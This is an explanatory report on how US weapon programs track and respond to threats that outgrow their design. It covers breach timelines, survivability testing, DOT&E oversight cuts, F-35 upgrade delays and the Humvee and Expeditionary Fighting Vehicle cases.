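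A program needs to know both when a threat will outgrow its defenses and how long a response would take. The intelligence center can estimate when a radar will pass the limit, and the program office knows how long a new jammer would take to design, test and install. The 2025 instruction calls for both kinds of information. It makes the services' acquisition chiefs responsible for rules under which program managers report gaps in their ability to outpace future threats, along with the actions they will take. The developing commands must also work with the intelligence agencies to identify how forecast threats would affect programs and the long-term viability of weapons already in service.

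### When a warning comes too late

Under the 2020 instruction, the service secretaries must compare the timeline of the advancing threat with the program's own timeline for each CIP. The goal is to plan and fund an upgrade or other remedy before a breach can occur. The invented aircraft, whose claim fails once P(hit) passes 0.125, shows how demanding this is. Suppose P(hit) is 0.10 today and rises by 0.005 a year as the enemy replaces its old radars:

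years to breach = (0.125 − 0.10) / 0.005 = 5

Now suppose the only available upgrade takes seven years. If analysts forecast today that the breach will occur in five years, and the program starts work at once, the upgrade arrives two years after the breach. By then, P(hit) has reached 0.135 and P(survive) has fallen to 0.946.

A program should therefore start work on a fix before the time to breach becomes shorter than the time needed to field it. To find the latest point to start, the program can subtract the enemy's expected progress during the upgrade from the CIP, the level at which the claim fails. Here that gives a second, lower threshold of 0.125 − 7 × 0.005 = 0.09, which the enemy passed two years ago.

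The seven years cover only the engineering. A board has to approve the change, and the money has to come through the budget process. If the center cannot watch continuously, it may also not notice the enemy's progress until its next review. The table adds two years for each of these delays.

| What the program allows for | Years | P(hit) at which it must start |
|---|---|---|
| The upgrade | 7 | 0.090 |
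| The upgrade and its approval and funding | 9 | 0.080 |
| All of these and a two-year wait for the next review | 11 | 0.070 |

These figures make the requirement to design for the threat ten years past IOC look less arbitrary. If the designers had made the aircraft meet its KPP against that later threat, its P(hit) at IOC would have been 0.075, leaving ten years before the breach. The upgrade, its approval and its funding would take nine of those years, so a further two-year wait would push completion past the breach. This assumes that the forecast was right.

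The upgrade also has to restore the margin. If it brings P(hit) back to only 0.10, the next breach is five years away, and another seven-year upgrade would be late even if work on it began immediately. To avoid this, each upgrade has to bring P(hit) down to 0.09 or lower when it enters service, so engineers have to design it against a threat that does not exist yet, as the original aircraft's designers did.

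The rate of 0.005 a year is itself a forecast. If the true rate is 0.003, the breach is about eight years away and the seven-year upgrade would arrive in time. If it is 0.008, the breach is about three years away and the upgrade would arrive almost four years late. Waiting a few years to find out would make the upgrade late even at the slower rate. Splitting the upgrade is a cheaper way to handle the doubt. If two of the seven years are design work and five are production and installation, the program can begin designing now for a small part of the total price and commit to production once analysts have more evidence. Some designs will turn out to be unnecessary, but an unused design is a small loss compared with an aircraft that spends four years below its requirement.

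### From a breach notice to a decision

When an intelligence center concludes that an enemy capability has passed a CIP, it notifies the program. Under the 2020 instruction, the program manager must then convene the Configuration Steering Board to consider how to mitigate the problem. The board normally meets once a year to review every change to a program's requirements and any significant technical change that may affect cost or schedule. Under the 2025 instruction, the program's intelligence analyst makes sure that relevant intelligence reaches the annual meeting, or works with the manager to bring the matter to an extra meeting.

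The board was an odd choice for this job. Congress made the services set up such boards in 2008 mainly to control costs by stopping people from adding requirements to programs already under way, and a breach brings the board requests for such additions. But its members have the authority to trade one requirement against another, and threat reviewers without that authority could only write a report. The members' habit of asking what a change will cost also helps when a program's managers use the threat as an excuse to ask for equipment they wanted anyway.

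The board can restore the original claim with an upgrade, but a change in tactics is faster. Suppose that by flying lower the crews cut P(detect) from 0.50 to 0.42 at the time of the breach, which lowers P(hit) from 0.125 to 0.105. If P(hit) then climbs at the old rate, it takes four more years to return to 0.125, which is longer than the two-year gap in the example. Flying lower burns more fuel and shortens range, though, so the program could meet its survivability KPP but miss another one as a result. The commander might instead send jamming aircraft as escorts or keep the aircraft away from the new radars. Either choice changes the conditions under which the claim holds, so someone has to correct the claim to match.

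The sponsor can also lower the requirement. Under the 2018 manual, a sponsor could update an approved requirements document and send significant changes to the authority that had approved it. Lowering the KPP from 0.95 to 0.94 would let the aircraft tolerate a P(hit) of 0.15 and meet the requirement on paper for five more years. This can be a legitimate decision, for example if the aircraft's missions now take it through fewer defended areas. Without such a reason, the program has only agreed to lose more aircraft, and it should record the decision that way.

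Outside the program, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviews CIP breaches "as required" and recommends responses to the sponsors of the requirement. Under the 2020 instruction, the chairman does this with the program office, the sponsors and representatives of the Functional Capabilities Boards, which are Joint Staff groups that each oversee one area of military capability. The chairman can only recommend, and the sponsor would have to propose any change in the requirement.

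### The joint review after the end of JCIDS

The Joint Staff's part in this process is now uncertain. For about two decades, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) governed how the services proposed requirements and how the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers who advise the chairman, approved them. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* ordered a replacement that would identify the most important joint needs faster, involve industry earlier and connect requirements more closely to budgets. At the end of January, Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the new framework redefines the council's role and gives the services more authority.

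The Joint Force Requirements Process has replaced JCIDS, and the Joint Staff's manual for it is dated 15 January 2026. The services are still rewriting their own rules to match. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) cites the new manual and applies until the service completes its permanent policy, instruction and guidebook. The 2025 instruction still refers intelligence centers to the JCIDS manual for their CIP procedures, and the 2020 instruction still describes the chairman's review by reference to JCIDS-era rules.

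The 2018 manual grouped CIP breach reviews with tripwire reviews, which bring a program back to the Joint Staff when its cost, schedule or quantities differ too much from the plan. It also expanded the guidance on CIP breaches and added an assessment at the start of each review, in which the lead Functional Capabilities Board checked whether the same breach affected other programs or systems. Sponsors had to address CIP breaches early, because the manual's format for the first requirements document now included them in the threat summary.

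The reform's public aims leave unclear whether this review will survive. Giving the services more authority suggests that each will handle its own breaches, and the Space Force's April memorandum has already dropped that service's rule for rechecking an intelligence certificate after a breach. But the 2018 manual strengthened the breach review even though it also gave the services more authority, including over many certifications, and limited sponsors' contacts with the council. Reformers can speed up approvals without weakening the checks that follow. Closer links between requirements and budgets could even help, if breach findings reach the people who allocate money.

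If the joint review does lapse, its check on other programs is the part most worth saving. A radar that breaches the CIP of an Air Force bomber probably threatens Navy strike aircraft as well, and a single service's steering board has no reason to check other services' programs. An analyst can do part of this check by searching the CIPs on the threat library's program pages for the same radar. But the search finds only programs that named the radar, while a board that knows the portfolio might also think of programs that should have named it.

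### Threats that no CIP covers

Suppose the invented aircraft's CIPs concern radars and missiles, and the enemy fields an infrared sensor, which detects engine heat and which nobody had named as a threat. The sensor finds the aircraft only 20 percent of the time, independently of the radar, which still finds it 40 percent of the time. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.52. P(hit) rises to 0.13 and P(survive) falls to 0.948, so the aircraft misses its KPP even though the enemy has breached no CIP. The periodic reviews help only if analysts look for threats missing from the CIP list as well as checking whether the enemy has passed the numbers on it.

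Several small improvements in the threat can also make the claim false. Each CIP in the example allows one probability to rise by a quarter, assuming the other three do not change. If all four rise by just 6 percent, the chance of loss grows by a factor of 1.06⁴, or about 1.26, which is more than the KPP allows, even though no capability comes close to its limit. A program can guard against this by setting each limit lower, though this causes more false alarms, or by recalculating the whole formula at every review. Recalculating is better because it tests the claim directly, but it requires the engineers to maintain their model long after the design is finished.

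The threat can also grow when an enemy steals information, even if none of its weapons improve. If a spy obtains the aircraft's radar cross-section at each frequency, the enemy may find that it can detect the aircraft by retuning radars it already owns, which raises P(detect). The Joint Staff treated such compromises as a separate trigger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 manual added an assessment for cases in which insiders compromise classified information, and the chairman's duty under the 2020 instruction covers compromises of program information as well as CIP breaches.

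A KPP can itself omit something that matters. The requirement of 0.95 applies to one encounter, so the aircraft still meets it if an enemy buys twice as many of the same missiles. But if the aircraft then faces twenty missiles instead of ten, its chance of surviving them all falls from 0.66 to 0.44, at the same 0.96 per encounter. A CIP on the number of missile batteries would catch this, but nobody deriving CIPs only from the per-encounter KPP would think to write one.

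### A breach that nobody pays to fix

A program may notice a breach promptly, hold the board meeting and still go years without fixing the problem. The 2020 instruction requires the meeting but sets no deadline for a fix, and an upgrade the board approves still needs money that the service may have committed to other things. Under the 2025 instruction, operating commands must submit new requirements, and help justify them, when a threat endangers a weapon already in service. Their request competes with the rest of the budget, including new aircraft that Congress may be more willing to fund than repairs to old ones.

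In the example, delay increases the number of aircraft lost. If the program gets its money immediately after the breach in year five, the seven-year upgrade arrives in year twelve. By then P(hit) is 0.16, P(survive) is 0.936, and an air force that sends a hundred aircraft through ten encounters each should expect to lose about forty-eight. If the money takes three years to arrive, the upgrade comes in year fifteen and the expected loss is about fifty-two. If the aircraft still met the KPP, the expected loss would be forty. The increase in any one year is too small to look like an emergency, which is partly why a service can keep postponing the upgrade.

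Congress treats cost overruns much more severely than changes in the threat. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, if a major program's unit cost grows by 25 percent over its current baseline, the Secretary of Defense must terminate the program unless the secretary certifies to Congress that it should continue. Applying the same rule to threats would backfire by canceling an aircraft just when the enemy became more dangerous, leaving crews to fly something older. Public certifications would also show an enemy which of its weapons work. The law is still a useful model because it requires a named official to decide by a fixed date whether to fix a problem or accept it. A classified version could require the decision authority to sign either a funded plan to fix the problem or a statement that the program will operate below its KPP, with the expected losses written beside the signature.

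## Testing survivability against current threats and updating fielded weapons

A threat baseline describes enemy weapons but doesn't show whether a US system can survive them. To find out, testers use threat representations, which are stand-ins for enemy systems. If a stand-in is a poor copy, the test can give precise results that are wrong for the real system. Enemy systems also keep changing after the tests end, so the services need ways to update weapons that troops already use.

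### From the threat baseline to a test plan

The program office describes its tests in a test and evaluation master plan. The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction requires the plan to compare the threat with the key performance parameters (KPPs) and include the expected cost of threat representations, such as surrogate missiles. A surrogate missile can take years to design and build, so a program that leaves it out of the early budget may not have one by its test date.

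The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the plan for programs on its oversight list. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists approvals of 28 master plans and test strategies and 87 individual test plans that year. The office rejected one master plan and one test plan, both because the programs had too few resources to check their simulations. It commonly attached conditions to its approvals, some because a survivability plan left out part of the system's network or threats such as cyber attack and jamming. A program with a conditional approval can keep to its schedule while the gap remains.

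The hypothetical aircraft from the earlier sections must have at least a 0.95 chance of surviving one missile encounter. Testers cannot fire live missiles at a piloted aircraft, so they collect evidence separately for each step of the encounter.

| Step | Where the evidence comes from | What stands in for the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The radar detects the aircraft | Flights over a test range, measurements of radar cross-section | A radar emulator or a captured radar |
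| The crew fires | Exercises and simulators with people playing the enemy | Operators using the enemy's known tactics |
| The missile hits | Simulation, checked against a few shots at drones | A model of the missile's seeker and guidance |
| The hit destroys the aircraft | Live shots at parts or whole aircraft on the ground | Real or surrogate warheads |

Even if the pilot were not at risk, counting losses would take too long. To show with 95 percent confidence that the aircraft meets the KPP, testers would need 59 encounters without a single loss, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. An aircraft whose true chance of survival is 0.96 meets the KPP but would get through all 59 only about 9 percent of the time. A test that allowed some losses and gave that aircraft an 80 percent chance of passing would need roughly 2,700 encounters. Simulations have to supply most of these, so the survivability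 claim depends on the models as much as on the flights.

### The live-fire law

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces that decision to rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an Army antiaircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed its tests. In 1986 Congress added the live-fire requirement, now 10 U.S.C. 4172, for major weapons with features that protect their users in combat, such as armored vehicles and crewed aircraft. These programs may not go beyond low-rate production until they have completed realistic survivability testing. Testers must fire munitions that the weapon is likely to face, or similar ones, at a weapon configured for combat. They mainly assess the danger to the crew.

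The secretary may waive the full test by certifying to Congress, normally by Milestone B, that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The department must then explain how it will evaluate survivability instead. After testing, the secretary reports the results to Congress.

The law depends on the threat baseline because analysts have to say which munitions the weapon is likely to face. But it requires a new test only when an upgrade to the US system is likely to affect its survivability significantly, not when the enemy's weapons change. Suppose live shots showed that a hit destroys the invented aircraft 40 percent of the time, and the enemy then fields a warhead that destroys it 55 percent of the time. With P(hit) still at 0.10, P(survive) would fall to 0.945 and the aircraft would miss its KPP. The live-fire report would still be accurate, but only for the old warhead. The Defense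 Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving beyond testing tied to acquisition and toward continuous testing and threat assessment.

The limit on production is also looser than it sounds, because "low-rate" production can run for years. The F-35 fighter completed its initial operational tests in September 2023. DOT&E published the combined report on those tests and the live-fire tests in February 2024, according to its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March, by which time Lockheed Martin had delivered hundreds of aircraft. A bad finding at that point could have led to repairs, but probably not to a different aircraft.

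### Validating a stand-in for the enemy

The 2020 instruction requires testers to use validated and accredited threat representations in operational tests. Verification, validation and accreditation are separate steps:

- **Verification** checks that the builders made the model or surrogate they meant to make.
- **Validation** compares it with what analysts know about the real weapon and states how far the two differ.
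- **Accreditation** is an official's decision that it is good enough for a particular test.

If a missile model has an accurate infrared seeker but a crude radar link, an official may therefore accredit it for tests of flares but not of jamming.

Small simulation errors matter when a design is close to its limit. Suppose the aircraft's true chance of loss is 0.052, slightly worse than the KPP allows, and the simulated missile hits 10 percent less often than the real one. The estimated chance of loss will be about 0.047, and the aircraft will pass. Validators need to report the size of this error as well as whether the model is acceptable, because an error that is acceptable for a strong design can hide the failure of a marginal one.

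Testers must also consider the threat expected at least ten years after initial operational capability. Threat models become harder to validate the further into the future they extend. Validators can compare a model of a current missile with recorded signals or a captured example, but for a missile that nobody has built, they have only physics and the analysts' forecast.

### TETRA

DOT&E and DIA set up the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA) in 2000 to connect testers with intelligence agencies. Its DIA analysts, engineers and modelers write threat analyses, oversee the validation of surrogates and help obtain foreign weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a chapter of the annual report, includes figures for fiscal 2025:

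- TETRA managed 130 intelligence analysis projects.
- It supported or oversaw 14 efforts to validate threat representations, including work for the F-35 and the B-21 bomber.
- It completed 20 radio-frequency, infrared and electro-optical threat models, plus more than 50 detailed models that respond to electronic warfare.
- With DOT&E, it delivered 30 threat systems to test sites.

Models that respond to electronic warfare are particularly useful for testing a jammer. A simple emitter sends out a radar's signal whatever the aircraft does, so a test against it shows only that the jammer transmits. A closed-loop emulator reacts as the real radar would, perhaps by changing frequency, so the crew can find out whether the jamming works.

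TETRA also maintains a database of about 3,380 threats and more than 2,000 representations, targets, models and foreign items. If each item stood in for a different threat, up to about 1,380 threats would have no stand-in. The real number could be lower, because one surrogate may imitate several missiles, or higher, because some threats probably have many models. Not every threat needs a stand-in, but testers who need one that doesn't exist may have to wait for somebody to build it.

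TETRA's staff also review VOLT reports. In fiscal 2025 they identified emerging threats for the Missile Defense System's report and passed DOT&E's concerns to the report's author. For another program, they checked that the report kept up with cyber threats and with weaknesses that artificial intelligence and cloud computing might introduce. These reviews give analysts some of the feedback they need from the people who use their work.

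DIA validates the largest programs' VOLT reports, and its analysts at TETRA help validate the models that testers use. If DIA misjudges a missile, the requirement, the model and the test may all contain the same error. A captured missile can expose the error because its performance does not depend on an American estimate. TETRA drew up a list of 50 priorities for obtaining foreign equipment in fiscal 2026, but the newest enemy weapons are usually the hardest to get.

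### Findings limited by missing stand-ins

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found testing adequate for 16 of the 26 systems it assessed, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Its reasons for the lower ratings included unvalidated models, test ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions, and vulnerability models that omitted some ways a weapon can fail.

DOT&E also judged the survivability of 12 systems and found six survivable. Over the previous nine years, it had found only 40 of 132 survivable. The increase could be due to chance, because if the underlying rate were still 30 percent, a group of 12 would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. DOT&E also lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of that year's 28 reports. Testing of the systems that got a survivability verdict focused more on cyber attack than on jamming or chemical, biological and nuclear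 threats, so some verdicts may cover only part of the threat.

A missing target limits what ship defense tests can show. Some anti-ship cruise missiles fly most of the way at moderate speed and then release a faster final stage, which leaves the ship's crew little time to react. In its fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E still listed a surrogate for these multi-stage missiles among the Navy's needs. Without one, testers can show that a ship stops simpler missiles but must extrapolate to the type that may be more dangerous.

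The Navy may also lose the old, remotely operated ship it fires at in these tests, which it uses so that a failed defense kills nobody. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) criticized the Navy's lack of a clear plan to replace the ship, and the Navy only partly agreed with a recommendation to decide how it will keep the capability. A better target would be of limited use without a ship the Navy could risk being hit.

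Missile defense tests have to support the claim that an interceptor will protect the people and forces behind it. DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report named realistic representation of emerging threats as the biggest challenge in testing interceptors, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Says Top Missile Defense Challenge Is Using Realistic Threat Stand-Ins*. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap*, reported that the Missile Defense Agency had withdrawn money from a modeling project and that DOT&E saw gaps in the tools for assessing new interceptors. Each launch covers only one target on one path, so testers need validated models for the other cases.

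Testing the F-35 requires the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots fly simulated jets in combat missions that open-air ranges can't fully reproduce. These simulations need accurate models of both sides, but the model of the F-35 with 30R08, the latest software for older jets, has not yet been accredited for operational tests. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the program expects accreditation in early fiscal 2027, more than three years after the software's original release date. DOT&E could not assess how well aircraft with this software would fight and survive, mainly because the software had been too unstable to test adequately.

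### Updating a weapon's data

Some changes in the threat require only new data. Many weapons carry intelligence mission data, the signatures and parameters they use to recognize and respond to other systems. For the invented aircraft, the data might list the frequencies and pulse patterns of each enemy radar and the jamming technique that works best against it. The program manager records these data needs in a life-cycle mission data plan. Under the 2020 instruction, the services must also require contractors to hand over technical data, including details of software algorithms, so that the program can work out which intelligence the weapon depends on.

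An update starts when a satellite, aircraft or ground station records a new radar signal. Analysts extract the signal's parameters, a laboratory puts them into a data file and tests it, and maintainers load the file onto the aircraft, all without new parts.

Mission data can help a crew avoid detection, although it cannot make the aircraft itself harder to see. The enemy's new radar in the first section raised P(detect) from 0.40 to 0.80 and cut P(survive) to 0.92. Suppose new data lets the aircraft recognize this radar early enough for the pilot to turn away or jam it, which lowers P(detect) to 0.55. P(survive) then rises to 0.945, still just short of the KPP. The update recovers most of the loss within a few months, but recovering the rest requires a slower fix.

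The F-35 depends heavily on such data. Its mission data files help its sensors search for and identify objects, and each set covers a particular region. A government laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida produces the American files. In the annual report for fiscal 2015, the test director found that the laboratory could not efficiently build and test files for the coming software. The department had budgeted $45 million in fiscal 2013 to upgrade the laboratory, but the program had still not ordered the equipment, which would take at least two years to obtain. The upgrade then planned would have left the laboratory less capable than one for foreign buyers. DOT&E's F-35 chapter for fiscal 2025 concentrates on software, hardware and testing, so recent public information on mission data is more limited.

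The files can contain only what collectors have recorded. In 2022, F-35s of the 388th Fighter Wing flew along NATO's eastern border after Russia invaded Ukraine. Colonel Craig Andrle, the wing's commander, later said that intelligence had identified one air defense system as a Russian-made SA-20, but the jet did not recognize it as one. He suggested that its operators might be using a war reserve mode, a way of operating that a military hides in peacetime so that nobody can record it. Quick updates help only after the enemy has revealed the signal, which may not happen until the first day of a war.

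### Updating software and hardware

Software updates take longer because new code can break old functions. The F-35 program planned to release its 30R08 software in March 2023 after three iterations, but by September 2025 it had gone through at least 13 and still had not released it. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports against the software in fiscal 2025, many concerning functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E blamed inadequate integration testing and inadequate regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken existing functions. In an earlier assessment of upgrade testing, DOT&E concluded that the program's process for continuous upgrades was not working.

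A program under pressure to counter a new radar may shorten regression testing. The updated software may then defeat that radar but lose the ability to track an older one. Survivability evidence from the previous version applies to the new one only if someone has checked that the functions it depends on still work.

Replacing hardware is the slowest way to update a fielded weapon. An F-35 upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 gives the aircraft new processors, memory and cockpit displays. Problems with the upgrade delayed deliveries, and some finished jets went into storage. The services then agreed to accept aircraft with reduced software, which lacked some combat capabilities that older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025 the manufacturer had delivered 158 jets in this configuration, none of which was combat-capable for the US services. New electronic warfare equipment will begin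 arriving only with a later production batch. However quickly the laboratory writes the data, a threat update that needs more processing power than the old computers have must wait for the new ones.

The program must also track changes in the aircraft itself. DOT&E reported that none of the services had made new in-flight measurements of the F-35's radar cross-section since the initial operational tests. It wants them to resume measuring two test aircraft of each variant, because wear and repairs can affect stealth.

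### Operating with a known weakness

Until an update arrives, commanders can restrict how they use the aircraft, or keep using it as before and accept more losses. Each response to a new threat has a different decision-maker and leaves a different record.

| Response | Rough time | Who decides | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mission data | Days to months | The operating command and the laboratory | The data file and mission data plan |
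| New software | Months to years | The program office and the sponsor | Test and deficiency reports |
| New hardware | Years | The steering board, the decision authority and budget officials | The revised requirement and budget, and a live-fire report if the law requires new tests |
| Restricted use | Hours to weeks | The operational commander | Orders, tactics and the concept of operations |
| Accepted risk | Immediate | The decision authority before fielding, commanders afterward | The acquisition strategy, then operational orders |

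Under the 2020 instruction, an acquisition strategy must state the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the program's planned measures. This gives officials a place to admit that a weapon cannot meet part of the threat. The record is harder to follow once the weapon is in service. A restriction on an aircraft may appear in a tactics manual but not in the aircraft's last survivability report. An officer who reads only the report would overestimate what the aircraft can do, and the manual might not explain why the restriction exists or when it can end.

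Restrictions also tend to weaken in wartime, when commanders most need the aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported in March that F-35s were flying missions over Iran after a year in which the program had fielded no new combat capability. The existing software may have been good enough to keep the jets safe from the defenses they met, but commanders had to choose missions without the promised upgrade.

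### The 2025 cuts to the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions he considered redundant or not required by law. He set its staff at 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Before the order, 106 of the office's 126 authorized civilian positions were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth estimated savings of more than $300 million a year.

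The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs to 173, according to the senator's office, which cited GAO's audit. DOT&E's report confirms that 173 programs were on the list at the end of September 2025, though POGO, a watchdog group, reports a drop from 251 to 152. Some programs left the list because officials had canceled or merged them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there were 5.8 programs for each civilian position, compared with about 2.5 for each filled position before the cuts. These ratios are rough because they count administrative staff but not military personnel or contractors.

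The cuts made it harder for the office to judge threats. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the officers who assess individual programs had taken on more work, often in fields where they lacked expertise, and Breaking Defense noted that electronic warfare was among the gaps. The officers also lost access for about two months to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, when its support contract stopped. Cuts to secure workspace made classified oversight harder. The threat library and the VOLT reports are on classified networks, so an officer without a secure terminal cannot compare a test plan with the threat it should cover.

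Faster programs may be affected most. As of February 2026, only 15 of about 110 programs on the department's middle-tier pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding were on the oversight list. DOT&E's officers told GAO that the services could use this pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Programs on the pathway may also rely on a threat report that nobody outside the program has validated. A weapon could therefore reach troops without an independent check of either the threat baseline or the test. In its transmittal letter, GAO asked Congress to consider whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that DOT&E oversees such programs.

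GAO's evidence comes largely from the remaining officers, who have an interest in seeing the staff restored. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and it identified no weapon that reached troops with a dangerous flaw because of the cuts. The latest adequacy figures are close to those of earlier years, but the fiscal year ended only four months after the order, and many of the tests began before it. An undocumented flaw would also be hard to find, because the officers who might have documented it are gone. Congress required a report on the reorganization's effects within 60 days of its 2026 appropriations law, but *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) found that DOT&E had not submitted it by May.

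Outsiders also lost much of the public record on July 30, 2026, when DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is reasonable because the reports name weapons and describe their faults. But Congress has required an unclassified version of the annual report, and POGO argues that a separate law requires the department to post it online. The restriction also does little against an adversary who has already copied the reports, and as of August 17, anyone who knew the address could still open many of them on the department's website.

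## Four weapon programs whose threat changed

On paper, a program office that learns an enemy has improved works out how this affects the weapon's survivability claim, then fixes the weapon or accepts that it is less survivable. Four programs show what officials have done in practice: the Humvee, the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV), the Zumwalt-class destroyer and the Army's Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA), a scout helicopter. Each program relied on an assumption about the enemy that stopped being true, and the services eventually replaced the weapon, cut the program short or canceled it. Officials made the decisions on the Humvee, EFV and Zumwalt between 2006 and 2011, when programs still used the VOLT report's predecessor, the System Threat Assessment Report. Only FARA, which began in 2018, belongs to the VOLT period.

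### The Humvee and the mine

The Army began buying the Humvee, a light four-wheeled truck, in the 1980s. It has a flat bottom and a low aluminum body, and the basic version has no armor. This design makes sense if the enemy is in front and the roads behind are safe. It is dangerous over a mine, because a flat floor close to the ground takes the full force of the blast, while a V-shaped hull pushes much of it out to the sides.

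American officers had plenty of evidence that the roads were often unsafe. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), mines caused 23 percent of US vehicle losses in World War II, 56 percent in Korea, 70 percent in Vietnam, 59 percent in the 1991 Gulf War and 60 percent in Somalia. In November 1991, an Army engineering center recommended building mine resistance into all future tactical vehicles. In June 1994, it reported that in Somalia even a Humvee with a mine-protection kit was a "death trap" if an antitank mine went off. The kit could withstand less than 12 pounds of explosive, and about two-thirds of anti-vehicle mines weigh more than 13 pounds.

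Both reports circulated throughout the Army and Marine Corps. Yet in 2001 the Army staff stopped an effort to buy a few more mine-protected vehicles, and in April 2002 an Army study found that there was still no separate formal requirement for one. Decades earlier, Rhodesia and South Africa had developed vehicles that nearly eliminated deaths from mines. The threat in Iraq was therefore an old one, and the 2003 invasion exposed many more Americans to it on the roads.

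The services first bolted armor onto their Humvees. On February 17, 2005, a Marine general in Iraq submitted an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant ambush protected (MRAP) vehicles, citing combat experience and casualty data. Marine Corps buyers had already seen a draft of the request, found nine possible suppliers, and planned to begin deliveries by March 2006.

In June 2005, the commandant of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with the M1114, a Humvee with factory-fitted armor. The command that handles requirements then stopped work on the MRAP request without ever putting it before the council that could have approved it, and an information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006. The commandant later told auditors that he had not intended his decision to stop the request.

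There were good arguments for the armored Humvee. Its production line was already running, most bombs at the time struck vehicles from the side, and the few MRAPs in Iraq had reliability problems. The general who signed the request later said the armored Humvee had met the threat of 2005 and he had expected MRAPs within two to five years. His written request, however, called the need urgent. He had wanted MRAPs because he thought insurgents would find a way around the new armor. They did, and attacks from beneath vehicles increased in the summer of 2006. If the council had approved the buyers' plan and the suppliers had kept to it, the first MRAPs would have arrived a few months earlier.

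Commanders in Iraq asked again in May and July 2006, this time through the Joint Staff, for a total of 1,185 vehicles. The department awarded the first contracts in November. In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top acquisition priority, and by November 2008 the program had shipped 12,073 vehicles. Field experience suggested that a Marine in an MRAP was between a fifth and a quarter as likely to be killed or injured as one in an armored Humvee.

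The length of the delay depends on where one starts counting. The first contracts came 15 years after the engineers' 1991 recommendation, 21 months after the general's request, and six months after the May 2006 request. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone with the power to buy had decided to do so. The formal threat information was accurate and widely distributed, but no particular official was obliged to act on it.

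### The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle

The Marine Corps began the EFV program in 1988. It wanted an armored vehicle that could leave a ship 25 miles offshore, carry 17 Marines over the water at 20 knots or more, and then fight inland beside tanks. That distance put the ships over the horizon, where planners expected them to be safer from weapons on the coast. Feickert (2011) explained to Congress in *The Marines’ Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV)* that planners did not foresee roadside bombs.

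Both parts of this picture were out of date by 2006. Insurgents in Iraq had been using roadside bombs since 2003, and the EFV had a flat bottom and little ground clearance. In July 2006, Hezbollah fired two cruise missiles from Lebanon. One hit an Israeli warship about 10 miles offshore, and the other hit an Egyptian ship 36 miles out, well beyond the distance at which the Navy planned to launch the EFV. The Navy could not easily move its ships farther back, because 25 miles was the vehicle's operating limit, and a 36-mile trip would have kept Marines at sea in a closed vehicle for more than an hour and a half.

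In June 2007, Representatives Gene Taylor and Roscoe Bartlett urged the Marine Corps to consider a V-shaped hull like the MRAP's, and the Corps started a 90-day study, according to Government Executive's *Marines weigh redesign of expeditionary fighting vehicle* (2007). By November, the Corps had decided on extra armor instead, arguing that a V-shaped hull would make the vehicle slower on the water, according to Government Executive's *Marines present armor upgrade plan for fighting vehicle* (2007). The hull that the new threat called for thus conflicted with the speed requirement that had shaped the whole vehicle.

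Crews were to attach the extra armor under the vehicle after coming ashore. Marine officials also argued that roadside bombs would not be a big concern early in a landing and that the EFV's mobility would protect it. Feickert noted that this might amount to assuming the problem away, since smaller and faster vehicles had failed to outrun bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Corps had in effect kept the design and narrowed its claim of survivability, which now held only if the enemy left crews enough time to fit the armor. That condition could be reasonable for a landing on an empty beach, but an enemy who knew about it would have good reason to put bombs near the beach.

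The program also missed a good opportunity to change the hull. In its 2006 trials the EFV averaged 4.5 hours between breakdowns and completed only two of eleven amphibious tests. In June 2007, the month of the lawmakers' request, the Corps decided to repeat the entire development phase. Engineers then planned almost 400 changes to make the vehicle more reliable, but they kept the flat hull because the Corps thought a V-shaped one would require a costly total redesign. The program passed its critical design review in December 2008, and GAO found the design stable. Such reviews check whether engineers have finished a design and whether its technology works, so a program can pass one with an outdated threat baseline.

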